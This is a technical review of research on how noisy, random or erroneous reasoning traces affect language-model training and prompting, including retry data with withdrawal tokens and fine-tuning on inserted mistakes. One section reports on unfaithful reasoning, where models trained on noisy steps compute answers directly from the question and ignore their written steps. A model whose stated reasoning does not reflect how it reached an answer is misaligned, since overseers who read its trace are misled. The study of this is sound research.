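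In a trace for 482 + 315, the first step adds 2 and 5 to get 7 and records that 48 and 31 remain. Static noise may change the written 48 to 93, but the following lines still add 8 and 1, then 4 and 3, and reach 797. With dynamic noise, the program itself holds 93, so it adds 3 and 1, then 9 and 3, and reaches 1247.

Averaging works for static noise because the tenth column is as reliable as the first. Suppose instead that the program scrambles the remaining part of the first number in 30% of columns and continues with the scrambled version. Ignoring chance matches, the second column then uses the right digit in about 70% of traces, the sixth in 17% and the tenth in 4%. By the tenth column, the label is little better than a random digit when judged against the question. The errors also come in runs, because a single scramble makes every later label in its trace unreliable. The question, the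 only source that static noise never corrupts, becomes a misleading guide to the later lines because they no longer follow from it.

A model could still learn every rule from this data by following the written trace and ignoring the question, because each line after a scramble is the correct consequence of the lines before it. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) reports that, on invented tasks with random variation in the intermediate steps, a model needed fewer examples when the examples showed those steps, and that the reduction was larger when the variation was greater. This happens because noise accumulates across steps, so it weakens the link between question and answer more than the link between one step and the next. For instance, if each of five steps goes to the right one of two states 80% of the time, the final state is right only 54% of the time. A model that sees only the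 final states therefore gets a much weaker signal than one that sees every step.

However, Pythia couldn't always follow the trace. When a line leaves out the steps of a subroutine, a scrambled number in those steps can lead to a result that the text doesn't explain. Havrilla and Iyer also note that scrambled numbers can make the traces much longer, which makes even the sequence of steps unpredictable.

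Their comparison of dynamic intensities with flip rates also needs care. The trace for one column of an addition lists seven new values. If each is scrambled independently with a probability equal to the intensity, an intensity of 0.5 leaves all seven intact in less than 1% of columns, and even an intensity of 0.1 does so in only 48%. A dynamic intensity of 0.5 therefore adds much more noise than a flip rate of 0.5. Propagated errors may well be worse at equal amounts of noise, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

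Havrilla and Iyer recommend that developers prioritize filtering out traces with propagated errors, and suggest that moderate local noise may do no harm. They tested only one small model on arithmetic, and expected larger models to be more robust. Misra and colleagues later put propagated errors into GSM8K solutions, which are closer to the traces developers use.

### The same noise in a prompt

Havrilla and Iyer also gave their traces to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as demonstrations. With six clean traces, it solved 92% of ten-digit additions, 37% of median problems and 27% of multiplications. GPT-3.5 couldn't follow the procedures and scored zero on every task.

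Flipped digits did much more harm in demonstrations than in training. GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell linearly to zero as the share of damaged demonstrations rose, much like that of the Pythia models trained on answers alone. On the median task it fell to 20%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the five numbers at random. Propagated errors ruined accuracy on both tasks even when they affected only a small share of the demonstrations. With deleted lines, accuracy first fell and then rose as the share of demonstrations with missing lines grew. GPT-4 could add long numbers well without any examples, so it could use its own method when a demonstration had hardly any steps.

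Six demonstrations contain a few dozen columns, compared with about 140,000 in the training set, so random errors have little chance to average out. But GPT-4 could already do the task without demonstrations, and it lost that ability when given the corrupted examples. Similarly, noisy demonstrations in the NoRa benchmark lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on family relations below its accuracy without demonstrations.

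Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's false equations did far less harm than the errors in Havrilla and Iyer's traces. Havrilla and Iyer attribute the difference to their use of an unfamiliar line-by-line procedure, which GPT-4 could learn only from the examples. This explains the addition results reasonably well. The median-finding and multiplication results are less informative, because GPT-4 followed even the clean traces poorly.

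### Random steps before a correct answer

A flip rate of 70% leaves some information in every digit. Lee and colleagues removed all information from some steps but kept every final answer correct. Their traces for three-digit addition label each column with the digit to write (A) and the carry (C). For 128 + 367, the clean trace is A 5, C 1; then A 9, C 0; then A 4, C 0; and the answer is 495. With clean traces, NanoGPT reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 examples. Lee and colleagues then trained the model on traces with random values for A, for C, or for both.

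The random labels slowed learning, but with enough examples the model still reached full accuracy. Averaging can't explain this, because completely random labels have no majority. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model uses any information the steps contain, and otherwise can gradually learn to add while ignoring them. A model trained on random digit sums can't learn to write correct ones, so it produces an invalid trace and then a correct answer.

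The experiment is also weak evidence that extra text before the answer helps, whatever it contains. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on bare sums in the usual notation, it never reached 100% accuracy. That comparison isn't conclusive, because traces in which only one kind of label is random still contain useful information in the other kind.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, found the point at which a model stops using its reasoning steps. They trained three-layer models from scratch on two million expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with all arithmetic modulo 97. In some examples they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct answer, and in others they changed a number in the question instead. The model can get the answer from the middle expression, which takes one operation,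 or from the question, which takes two. To find out which it used, they changed the middle expression at test time and checked whether the answer changed.

When few of the training steps were wrong, the answer followed the written step. Above a critical noise level, changing the step hardly affected the answer, because the model was working directly from the question. This critical level depended on the noise in the questions and was higher than it, so the model kept relying on the step even when the step was somewhat less reliable than the question. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for the simpler calculation. In support, they found that the model was less likely to skip the step when longer questions made skipping it harder.

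At moderate noise levels, the models changed their method during training. They first learned the format, then calculated from the written step, and later calculated from the question instead, with a period of greater uncertainty in between. This matches the gradual learning Lee and colleagues describe. The switch means that high answer accuracy after noisy training doesn't show that the model has learned to reason through its trace.

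All of these models had correct answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning from answers, errors in the reference answers corrupt the only training signal. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of up to 11.4% as the share of wrong reference answers increased, and models did better when rewarded only for the correct format than when rewarded based on wrong answers. Noise in pretraining can matter less. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Moderate noise in the pretraining data lowered some models' accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning but had little effect on how many samples they then needed.

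### How many more examples noise costs

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a theory of what a trace is worth as training data and how noise reduces that worth. They treat learning as a search among candidate procedures. Each procedure *h* turns a problem *x* into a trace and an answer, and an example rules out every procedure that would have produced something else. The information that separates two procedures is

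$$I(h_1, h_2) = -\log P_x\left[h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\right]$$

Imagine a faulty way of adding that gets 1% of answers wrong but writes a different line somewhere in half of all traces. Judged by answers alone, the information separating it from the correct method is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. With traces it is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so each example is worth roughly 69 times as much. For a finite set of candidates *H* and noise-free examples, Altabaa and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice:

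$$m = \frac{\log |H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

Here ε is the acceptable error rate in the answers, δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it, and *I*(ε) is the information that distinguishes the correct procedure from the most similar procedure with an error rate above ε.

Noise enters as a channel between the true trace and the one the learner sees. In their worked example, the channel delivers the true trace and answer with probability 1 − *e* and otherwise draws a replacement at random from all *N* possibilities, including the true one. How well the learner can still tell two originals apart depends on the capacity factor, which for this channel is

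$$C_Q = (1 - e)\,\log\left(1 + \frac{N(1-e)}{e}\right)$$

It falls as *e* rises and reaches zero only at *e* = 1. Altabaa and colleagues use it to bound how badly any learning method must do in the worst case:

$$P\left[\text{error} \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right] \geq 1 - \frac{m \, C_Q \, \bar{I} + \log 2}{\log M}$$

*M* is the largest number of procedures for which every pair disagrees on at least a fraction ε of answers, and *Ī* is the average information between two procedures, taken over the most favorable mix of candidates. The bound depends on the number of examples *m* and the capacity factor only through their product, so halving the capacity factor doubles the number of examples needed to keep the bound the same.

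Applying the formula to a single digit (*N* = 10) gives an idea of the scale, though Altabaa and colleagues don't make this simplification.

| Error level *e* | Capacity factor | Minimum examples, relative to *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.83 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.58 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 5.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | no number is enough |

The theory predicts that random noise mainly increases the number of examples a model needs, slowly at first and then steeply. Lee and colleagues observed such an increase, though their models could also learn from the correct answers. The theory's figures are also compatible with Havrilla and Iyer's results for addition. Their dataset was about 20 times larger than clean traces required, which would be enough for a 14-fold increase at a flip rate of 0.7 but not a 91-fold increase at 0.9. The agreement may be a coincidence,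 because the bound gives only the minimum number of examples any method needs, and a real model may need far more.

The channel describes only static noise, which is damage to a finished trace. It doesn't cover propagated errors, where the procedure continues from a mistake to produce the later lines, so the theory can't explain why propagated errors did more harm than static noise.

Altabaa and colleagues also show that training on traces can work worse than training on answers alone. If no candidate procedure can reproduce the traces in the data, a learner that counts a trace as wrong whenever any part of it differs will score every candidate as equally bad, even if the answers alone would have identified the right one. With 70% of digits flipped, a ten-digit trace has no errors only about six times in a million, so such a learner would get almost nothing from Havrilla and Iyer's data.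 A language model's loss is instead a sum over individual tokens, so each correct digit that remains is still evidence for the correct procedure.

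## Pretraining on mistakes followed by corrections

Ye and colleagues pretrained models on retry data, in which a retraction marks each mistake, whereas the wrong lines in Havrilla and Iyer's arithmetic traces were unmarked. The models have the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small and were trained only on iGSM problems. Ye and colleagues count a solution as correct only if a program can verify every step, so their accuracy figures measure the validity of the trace as well as the final answer.

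### Signs of an error in a model trained on correct solutions

Ye and colleagues first examined models trained only on correct solutions. Such a model typically errs by starting a sentence about a quantity when some of the inputs needed to compute it don't have values yet. It can't erase the words it has already written, so the solution fails.

A probe tests whether the model's internal state reflects the error at that moment. The probe is a small classifier that reads the last hidden layer just after "Define … as" and predicts whether the quantity is ready to be computed. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the classifier and a small correction to the input embeddings, so most of the information must come from what the model already computes.

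The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, even on the hardest problems, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. These mistakes are probably the hard cases, since the model seldom names a quantity that is obviously not ready. Ye and colleagues point out that 60% is still far better than guessing, because a probe this accurate rarely gives false alarms. They suggest that errors become easier to detect once the name is written, because the model no longer has to choose among all the quantities and can focus on the inputs of one.

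They then used the probe during generation. Whenever it indicated an error, a program deleted the sentence and the model sampled another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with op = 23, the hardest in the standard test, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions and continues the most probable ones, made no noticeable difference even with 32 candidates.

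If every detected error had been replaced with a correct step, catching 60% of first mistakes would have cut the failures from 22% to about 9%. The new samples must therefore often have been wrong too. Each new sample is also another chance for an imperfect probe to accept a bad step. A perfect detector, which used the true dependency graph, improved accuracy much more.

### Retry data

Ye and colleagues next pretrained models on retry data. Before each sentence of a correct solution, with a probability *p* called the retry rate, a program opens a sentence about a randomly chosen quantity that isn't ready and adds the withdrawal token, written here as BACK. The program may then insert another mistake in the same place, again with probability *p*. At a high retry rate, the manatee solution could look like this:

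```
Define Salt Marsh's Organ as BACK.
Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18.
Define Manatee's Organ as BACK.
Define Manatee's Salivary Gland as BACK.
Define Salt Marsh's Manatee as A; so A = 3 + w = 21.
Define Manatee's Salivary Gland as Q; so Q = A = 21.
Define Salt Marsh's Organ as BACK.
Define Manatee's Organ as m; so m = Q + w = 16.
Define Salt Marsh's Organ as z; so z = A × m = 14.
```

Each mistake breaks off before any calculation, so the trace contains no false numbers. All the errors are errors of order.

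The probability of at least *k* insertions before a given sentence is *p*ᵏ. Summing these probabilities gives the expected number of insertions:

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This comes to one insertion for every four sentences at a retry rate of 0.2, and one for every sentence at 0.5.

All models trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the standard problems. Insertions use up some of those tokens, so models trained on retry data saw fewer problems. The learning rate was the one that worked best for error-free data. Both choices favor the model trained on error-free data.

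The table gives percent accuracy at op 23 for two versions of the dataset, one with the question after the facts and one with it before. In the masked runs, the loss excludes the wrong openings.

| Retry rate | Insertions per sentence | Question last | Question last, masked | Question first | Question first, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
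| 0.1 | 0.11 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 90.6 | – | 90.2 | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

With one mistake per sentence, the share of failed solutions fell from about 22% to 6%. On the harder version of iGSM, accuracy on problems requiring 32 operations rose from 84.0% to 93.9% when the question came last.

Masking did not consistently help. At retry rates up to 0.2, it lowered accuracy when the question came last and raised it when the question came first. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating the solution, so differences of a few points between neighboring cells mean little, but the upward trend is much larger.

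### Why the model doesn't learn to make the mistakes

At a retry rate of 0.2, the unmasked models withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, even on long problems. If they had imitated their training data, they would have withdrawn three steps in a twelve-sentence solution. Their correct solutions also contained almost no unnecessary operations on the standard tests. Ye and colleagues interpret such short solutions as evidence that the model plans ahead, and later experiments tested this interpretation.

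The explanation resembles the one for flipped digits. Suppose that *c* quantities are ready at some point and *w* are not, and that the training solutions choose evenly among those that are ready. Each correct choice then has probability (1 − *p*)/*c*, and each mistake has probability *p*/*w*. The correct choices remain the most probable as long as

$$\frac{1-p}{c} > \frac{p}{w}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{w}{w+c}$$

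Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight possible errors. At a retry rate of 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each error about 6%. They would all be equally likely at a retry rate of 0.8.

As with the digits, this protects the model only if it writes its most probable continuation, or something close to it. The formula also doesn't fully explain why, at a retry rate of 0.5, the unmasked models withdrew two to four steps per problem, since the correct choices should usually still have been the most probable. This is possibly because a model writes a name piece by piece. If several wrong quantities begin with the same word, their probabilities add up, and that word can become the most probable start. Masking reduced the number of withdrawals.

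The protection would fail if the mistakes were predictable. If the same wrong quantity always appeared at a given step, it would be more probable than a single correct one whenever *p* exceeded 0.5. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random and consistent errors, though without corrections. Each problem in the training data appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. An 86-million-parameter model that always wrote its most probable token solved 52.8% of test problems when the errors were random and 35.5% when they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

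Krestnikov also measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. The correct solution received 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent rule, where 50% means no preference. With random errors, correct solutions had only a modest advantage in total probability, and some of their advantage in generation probably came from the wrong answers splitting the remaining probability. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions four to one, models preferred the error in 90% of comparisons. Predictable mistakes in retry data should do less damage, because the model would also learn to withdraw them.

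### Cheaper mistakes

Ordinary worked solutions come without a dependency graph, so a program can't identify which steps would be premature. Ye and colleagues tried two substitutes. One inserts the opening of a random later sentence from the same solution. The other inserts any quantity in the problem that the solution hasn't used yet, whether or not the solution needs it. The table compares them with the original method at op 23, with the question last and no masking. The model trained on error-free data scored 77.7%.

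| Retry rate | Quantity that isn't ready | Later step | Unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 81.6 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 61.1 | 83.2 |

At moderate error rates, inserting later steps as mistakes worked almost as well here as inserting genuine mistakes. With the question first, however, later steps did worse at a rate of 0.2, scoring 82.7% against 88.3%. Inserting them requires no understanding of the problem, and Ye and colleagues think they teach the model not to skip steps. Unused quantities should also discourage irrelevant calculations, but the model trained without errors hardly ever made any on these problems, so there was little room for improvement.

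A later step inserted as a fake mistake isn't always wrong, because in many solutions two steps could come in either order. The trace then withdraws a good step, which may explain the collapse at a rate of 0.5. Another possible cause is that the fake mistakes become predictable near the end of a solution. Only one later step remains before the next-to-last sentence, so at a rate of 0.5 it appears there as often as the correct step. Masking stops the model from learning to write the fake mistakes, so it should have helped if this were the cause, but it lowered accuracy further, to 43.9%. Masking leaves the BACK token in the loss, so a masked model could still have learned to withdraw good steps.

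### Adding the skill after pretraining

Most developers start from an existing model, so Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the error-free model on retry data. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update to some of them. The update's rank determines how much it can change the model. At a retry rate of 0.2, the lowest rank reduced accuracy at op 23 from 77.7% to 63.3%, or to 74.3% with masking. The highest rank reached only 78.8%, even though this fine-tuning used as many tokens as pretraining.

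Fine-tuning all the weights on the same number of tokens raised accuracy to 88.3%, which was no better than pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens. Ye and colleagues therefore call it continued pretraining and recommend including retry data from the start. A tiny adjustment to the model was enough for detecting mistakes, but they conjecture that correcting them requires larger changes to the weights because the model must revise its internal computation to find another step.

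The LoRA result may be less general than it looks. LoRA changed only the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, leaving the feed-forward layers unchanged. The failure could therefore depend on which weights could change, as well as on how much. Full fine-tuning succeeded, which shows that a model can learn to correct itself after error-free pretraining. However, Wu and colleagues later failed to elicit self-correction by fine-tuning small instruction-tuned models on inserted errors.

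### Database queries

In the closest replication, *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenCoder, a pretrained programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn questions about a database into SQL queries. They had GPT-4o write reasoning steps for 9,135 training examples, then inserted random later steps followed by BACK. They scored each query by running it and comparing its result with that of the reference query.

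Before this training, a probe on the frozen model distinguished correct steps from inserted ones with 82% accuracy, well above chance but below the 99% on iGSM. Training all the weights on error-free steps gave 54.7% accuracy on the queries. Retry data gave between 56.5% and 58.7%, with the best result at a rate of 0.2. The largest improvement, 4 points, is much smaller than on iGSM. On the questions labeled challenging, a rate of 0.3 raised accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while a rate of 0.4 lowered it to 34.6%. The reported margins of error cover repeated generation from one trained model, not variation between training runs.

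LoRA failed here as well, with accuracies between 11.7% and 50.1% depending on the rank. Raczkowska and colleagues compared these models with a model whose weights were all trained on error-free steps. The comparison included no LoRA model trained on error-free steps, so it can't show whether the problem was learning from corrections or learning this task with LoRA at all.

They also asked whether the model had learned to correct itself or had only benefited from more varied training data. In its outputs, the tokens before BACK had lower probabilities than the tokens after it, which they interpreted as uncertainty followed by a confident correction. This is weak evidence of self-correction because the inserted steps in the training data were random, so a model that had only learned to imitate them would also assign each one a low probability.

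### Better first attempts

An experiment with proteins shows that corrections may account for only a small part of an improvement. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models to read the amino acid sequence of a peptide (a short protein) from mass spectrometry data. They inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by a "reflect" token and the correct amino acid, and masked the wrong ones. In the best version, 90% of the sequences contained an insertion.

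The share of peptides that the model got entirely right rose from about 52% to 60%, averaged over nine species. The model used the reflect token in only 4.5% of its sequences, and only 12.7% of those reflections corrected an error. Reflection therefore corrected errors in about 0.6% of sequences, too few to explain a gain of 8 points, so most of the gain must have come from better first attempts. Zhang and colleagues partly credit reduced overfitting, since the program inserted new errors each time a sequence appeared, which made the sequences harder to memorize. Making these insertions only during fine-tuning had little effect, and the resulting model never used the reflect token.

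Overfitting probably doesn't explain the iGSM results, because Ye and colleagues generated new problems throughout training. Corrections could account for the gain. At a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy at op 23 rose by 14 points, and the model made up to 0.3 withdrawals per problem, enough for successful corrections to produce a gain of that size. Training on withdrawn mistakes may also have improved the model's first choice at each step, but Ye and colleagues didn't measure how often that choice was right.

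Fine-tuning on long traces in which a model checks its own answers has a similar effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on traces with more of this reflection mainly improved models' first answers and did little to help them correct wrong ones. Increasing the share of training traces in which reflection corrected a wrong answer didn't change this.

Learning to predict corrections can also fail to improve accuracy at all. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol located errors in the wrong solutions of two Qwen3 models, and a teacher with access to the right answer wrote continuations that corrected them. After training on these, the models assigned higher probabilities to corrections they hadn't seen, but they didn't reliably recover from errors more often. The pilot used at most 25 test questions per model, and the models already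 answered 86 to 92% of them correctly before this training.

### Reflection from ordinary pretraining

Ye and colleagues suspected that ordinary text contains few immediate corrections, because people who notice a mistake while writing usually delete it. Even so, models pretrained on ordinary text have some ability to recover from errors. Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) with 40 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, which are copies saved at different stages of pretraining. Each checkpoint received a problem, a worked solution with an error that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait," to continue from. The problems came from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

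When the wrong solutions contained inserted errors, the model reached the right answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. When the wrong solutions were the model's own, it did so in 154. One right answer is easy to reach because some of the datasets contain thousands of problems, so the trend over pretraining is more informative. With inserted errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, and the average correlation was 0.76.

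When models were tested on their own errors, they improved much more steadily with computing power at acknowledging mistakes than at correcting them. On GSM8K, the correlation with computing power was 0.75 for the acknowledgment rate and 0.26 for accuracy. This resembles the gap between detection and correction on iGSM. But the test of the models' own errors used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, so they were especially hard.

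The prompt also supplied the word "Wait," which pretrained models seldom write on their own. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to competition problems, although the model's hidden states already differed between contexts that led to reflection and contexts that didn't. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Qwen3-14B scored 12% on a test of error correction with its reasoning mode off. Appending "Wait" raised its score to 87%, slightly above the 84% it scored with reasoning on. These models could often correct an error but rarely started to without a cue.

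Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where language models' habit of writing "wait" comes from. OLMo-3 wrote the word 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base model didn't use it. With reinforcement learning alone, the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 runs, although accuracy on competition problems rose by a median of 43 points across the runs.

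This helps explain why reflection in DeepSeek's R1-Zero seemed to arise from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before reinforcement learning began, and that more frequent reflection afterwards did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Counting how often a model writes "wait" doesn't show whether it uses the word to correct anything, so Kou and colleagues also gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one inserted arithmetic error. After all its pretraining stages, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47% of cases with an error and 20% of cases without one. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 74% and 25%. The evidence about the origin of the model's use of "wait" is observational, because mid-training also changed much else. For example, OLMo-3's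 accuracy on the same kind of competition problems rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during that stage.

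## Fine-tuning on inserted errors

Training on recoveries is an old idea in robotics. An imitation learner copies what an expert does in each situation. If the expert never errs, the examples contain no situations that follow an error, so the learner has nothing to copy after its first slip. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that a task has *T* steps, that each step costs at most 1, and that the learner departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Then

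$$\text{cost(learner)} \leq \text{cost(expert)} + T^2\varepsilon$$

The learner can make an error at each of *T* steps, and one error can spoil up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 1%, the learner spoils at most 4 extra steps on average in a 20-step task and 16 in a 40-step task. On some tasks, the number does grow in proportion to *T*².

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), has the learner act and the expert say what to do in each situation the learner reached. It adds the expert's answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The extra cost then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², provided the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

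Inserting artificial mistakes is easier than consulting an expert about real ones. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported testing inserted mistakes on language models. They took the idea from a self-driving system that had learned only from correct driving and drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

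### Multiplication and Sudoku

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. For each task, one copy of each model was fine-tuned on correct traces only, and a second copy on a mixture in which 20% of the traces contained one to four errors at random places. At each of these places, a program inserted a wrong step and the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" before the correct step. The loss excluded only the wrong step.

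The first task was multiplying four-digit numbers. For 1234 × 5678, the trace multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5, then adds the results in three steps. One of these additions is 9872 + 86380 = 96252, and an inserted error might change the sum to 106252, as if from an extra carry. Wu and colleagues chose the types of error by looking at mistakes that fine-tuned models made. Half of the wrong additions have a carry error, and the rest have one or two wrong digits or are off by a random amount.

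The second task was 4×4 Sudoku, where the correct traces fill only cells that have one possible number left. Half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, and the rest filled a cell that still had several possible numbers. When Wu and colleagues inserted only invalid moves, the models didn't learn to correct errors.

On 1,000 test problems, the inserted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. The multiplication results are hard to interpret for two of the models. Qwen already scored 92% after training on correct traces, which left little room for improvement, while Llama scored 2% and probably couldn't carry out many of the corrections.

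### Recognition and correction

Wu and colleagues then tested error correction directly by cutting off traces just after the first error and having the error-trained model continue them. They counted an error as recognized if the model wrote the admission next, and as corrected if the following step was right. The table gives their reported rates in percent.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Model-generated errors |
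|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99 | 40 |

Wu and colleagues call the errors in the last column on-policy, but the copy trained on correct traces made those errors, and a different copy had to correct them. The two copies probably make similar mistakes because they started from the same weights and learned the same task.

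On multiplication, Qwen still recognized most of these errors but corrected only about half of those it recognized. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original error a quarter of the time. Neither sampling less probable tokens nor giving the admission and the correction more weight in the loss significantly changed Qwen's results.

A similar gap appears in much larger models. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model that continued a student's wrong solutions often ended with the student's wrong answer, which it rarely gave when it started from scratch. When the teacher was asked to find errors in the same solutions, 73 to 81% of the steps it flagged contained errors, regardless of how often it could recover from them. These percentages don't measure how many errors it missed.

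### Why coverage was not enough

To check whether the inserted errors resembled real ones, Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication traces with a real error from each model and had their program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the model had failed. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. For 70% of Qwen's errors, a single insertion had more than a 15% chance of matching the error exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training data contained the right errors, but that the models didn't learn to correct them in the contexts where they naturally occur. They measured coverage only for multiplication, so poor coverage could still explain part of the steeper fall on Sudoku.

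A rough calculation, not from Wu and colleagues, shows why context matters. A multiplication trace has seven calculations, and Qwen gets 92% of the traces right. If all seven are equally hard, it gets about 1.2% of individual calculations wrong, so a program that inserts errors at random places will put almost 99% of them where Qwen would have been right. The model can spot these errors because they differ from the results it would have written itself.

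A model that flagged a mistake whenever the written result looked improbable would do well on nearly all of this training data. But it would miss its own errors, because it writes results that look probable to it. If it then repeated the calculation, it would probably get the same wrong result. Wu and colleagues also interpret the repeated errors as a sign that the model still assigns the wrong step the highest probability. The rest of this explanation is untested, and the explanation as a whole can't be complete, since Qwen recognized 78% of the model-generated errors on multiplication.

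Other evidence suggests that models remain confident when they make errors. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence after each step. At the first error in a solution, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

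The models did respond when Theron changed the stated confidence. Writing 10% instead of 95% after the wrong step raised accuracy by 4 to 23 points, but writing 10% after a correct step lowered it by up to 23 points. Stated confidence is also a crude measure of what a model has detected, since the iGSM probe found signs of many mistakes in the model's internal state.

*Self-Correction Bench* places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces with corrections reduced this gap by 76%. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, but the errors in this test came from outside the model, and Wu and colleagues' models also learned to handle such errors. When models' own natural errors were presented as a user's,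 the models caught only 4 to 11% of them.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Wu and colleagues first suspected that error injection failed on multiplication because checking a product is about as hard as computing it. They tested this explanation on Sudoku, where a move is easier to check than to find. They reject it because the method also failed on Sudoku, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen and Llama gained more on Sudoku than on multiplication, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen recognized far fewer model-generated errors on Sudoku, which is the opposite of what it predicts.

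The comparison is also imperfect because some of the Sudoku errors are hard to check. A number that repeats one in its row is easy to spot, but noticing that a cell still had two candidates requires working out both.

Immediate corrections can't account for all of Qwen's gain of roughly 10 points on Sudoku. If it recognized only 8% of its errors, such corrections could have added at most 8 points, even if it had failed every problem before. The rest of the gain must have come from later corrections, which the test didn't count, or from better first attempts.

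### Comparison with retry pretraining

Ye and colleagues also inserted random errors followed by corrections, and their models improved greatly. The two experiments differ in many ways, so we can't be certain which differences explain the results.

| Difference | Retry pretraining | Wu and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | From random weights | After pretraining and instruction tuning | Full fine-tuning also worked on iGSM |
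| Amount of data | About 39 billion tokens | At most 41 million tokens | Untested |
| Errors per correct step | 0.05 to 1 | About 0.07 in multiplication | More errors helped in pretraining; untested in fine-tuning |
| Type of error | Starting a quantity too early | False result or wrong move | No direct comparison |
| Masking | With and without | Always | No consistent effect in pretraining |
| Ease of detection | Inputs visibly missing | Often requires a new calculation | Conjecture |

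The training stage alone can't explain the failure, because full fine-tuning worked on iGSM. However, that run used as many tokens as pretraining, and a shorter one might not be enough. LoRA fine-tuning failed on iGSM, but Wu and colleagues don't mention using LoRA. Masking is also an unlikely cause.

The amount of data could matter a lot. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates, each on four traces of at most 1,024 tokens. These settings imply about 20,000 inserted errors, although the paper reports about 100,000. If only 1.2% of the errors fell on calculations that are difficult for Qwen, its training included between 240 and 1,200 useful examples on multiplication. With a thousand times as much text, even randomly placed errors would often land where a model tends to fail.

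Errors were also relatively sparse in the multiplication experiments. Masked pretraining on iGSM helped much less at similarly low retry rates than at a rate of 0.5, so the modest gains on multiplication are less surprising.

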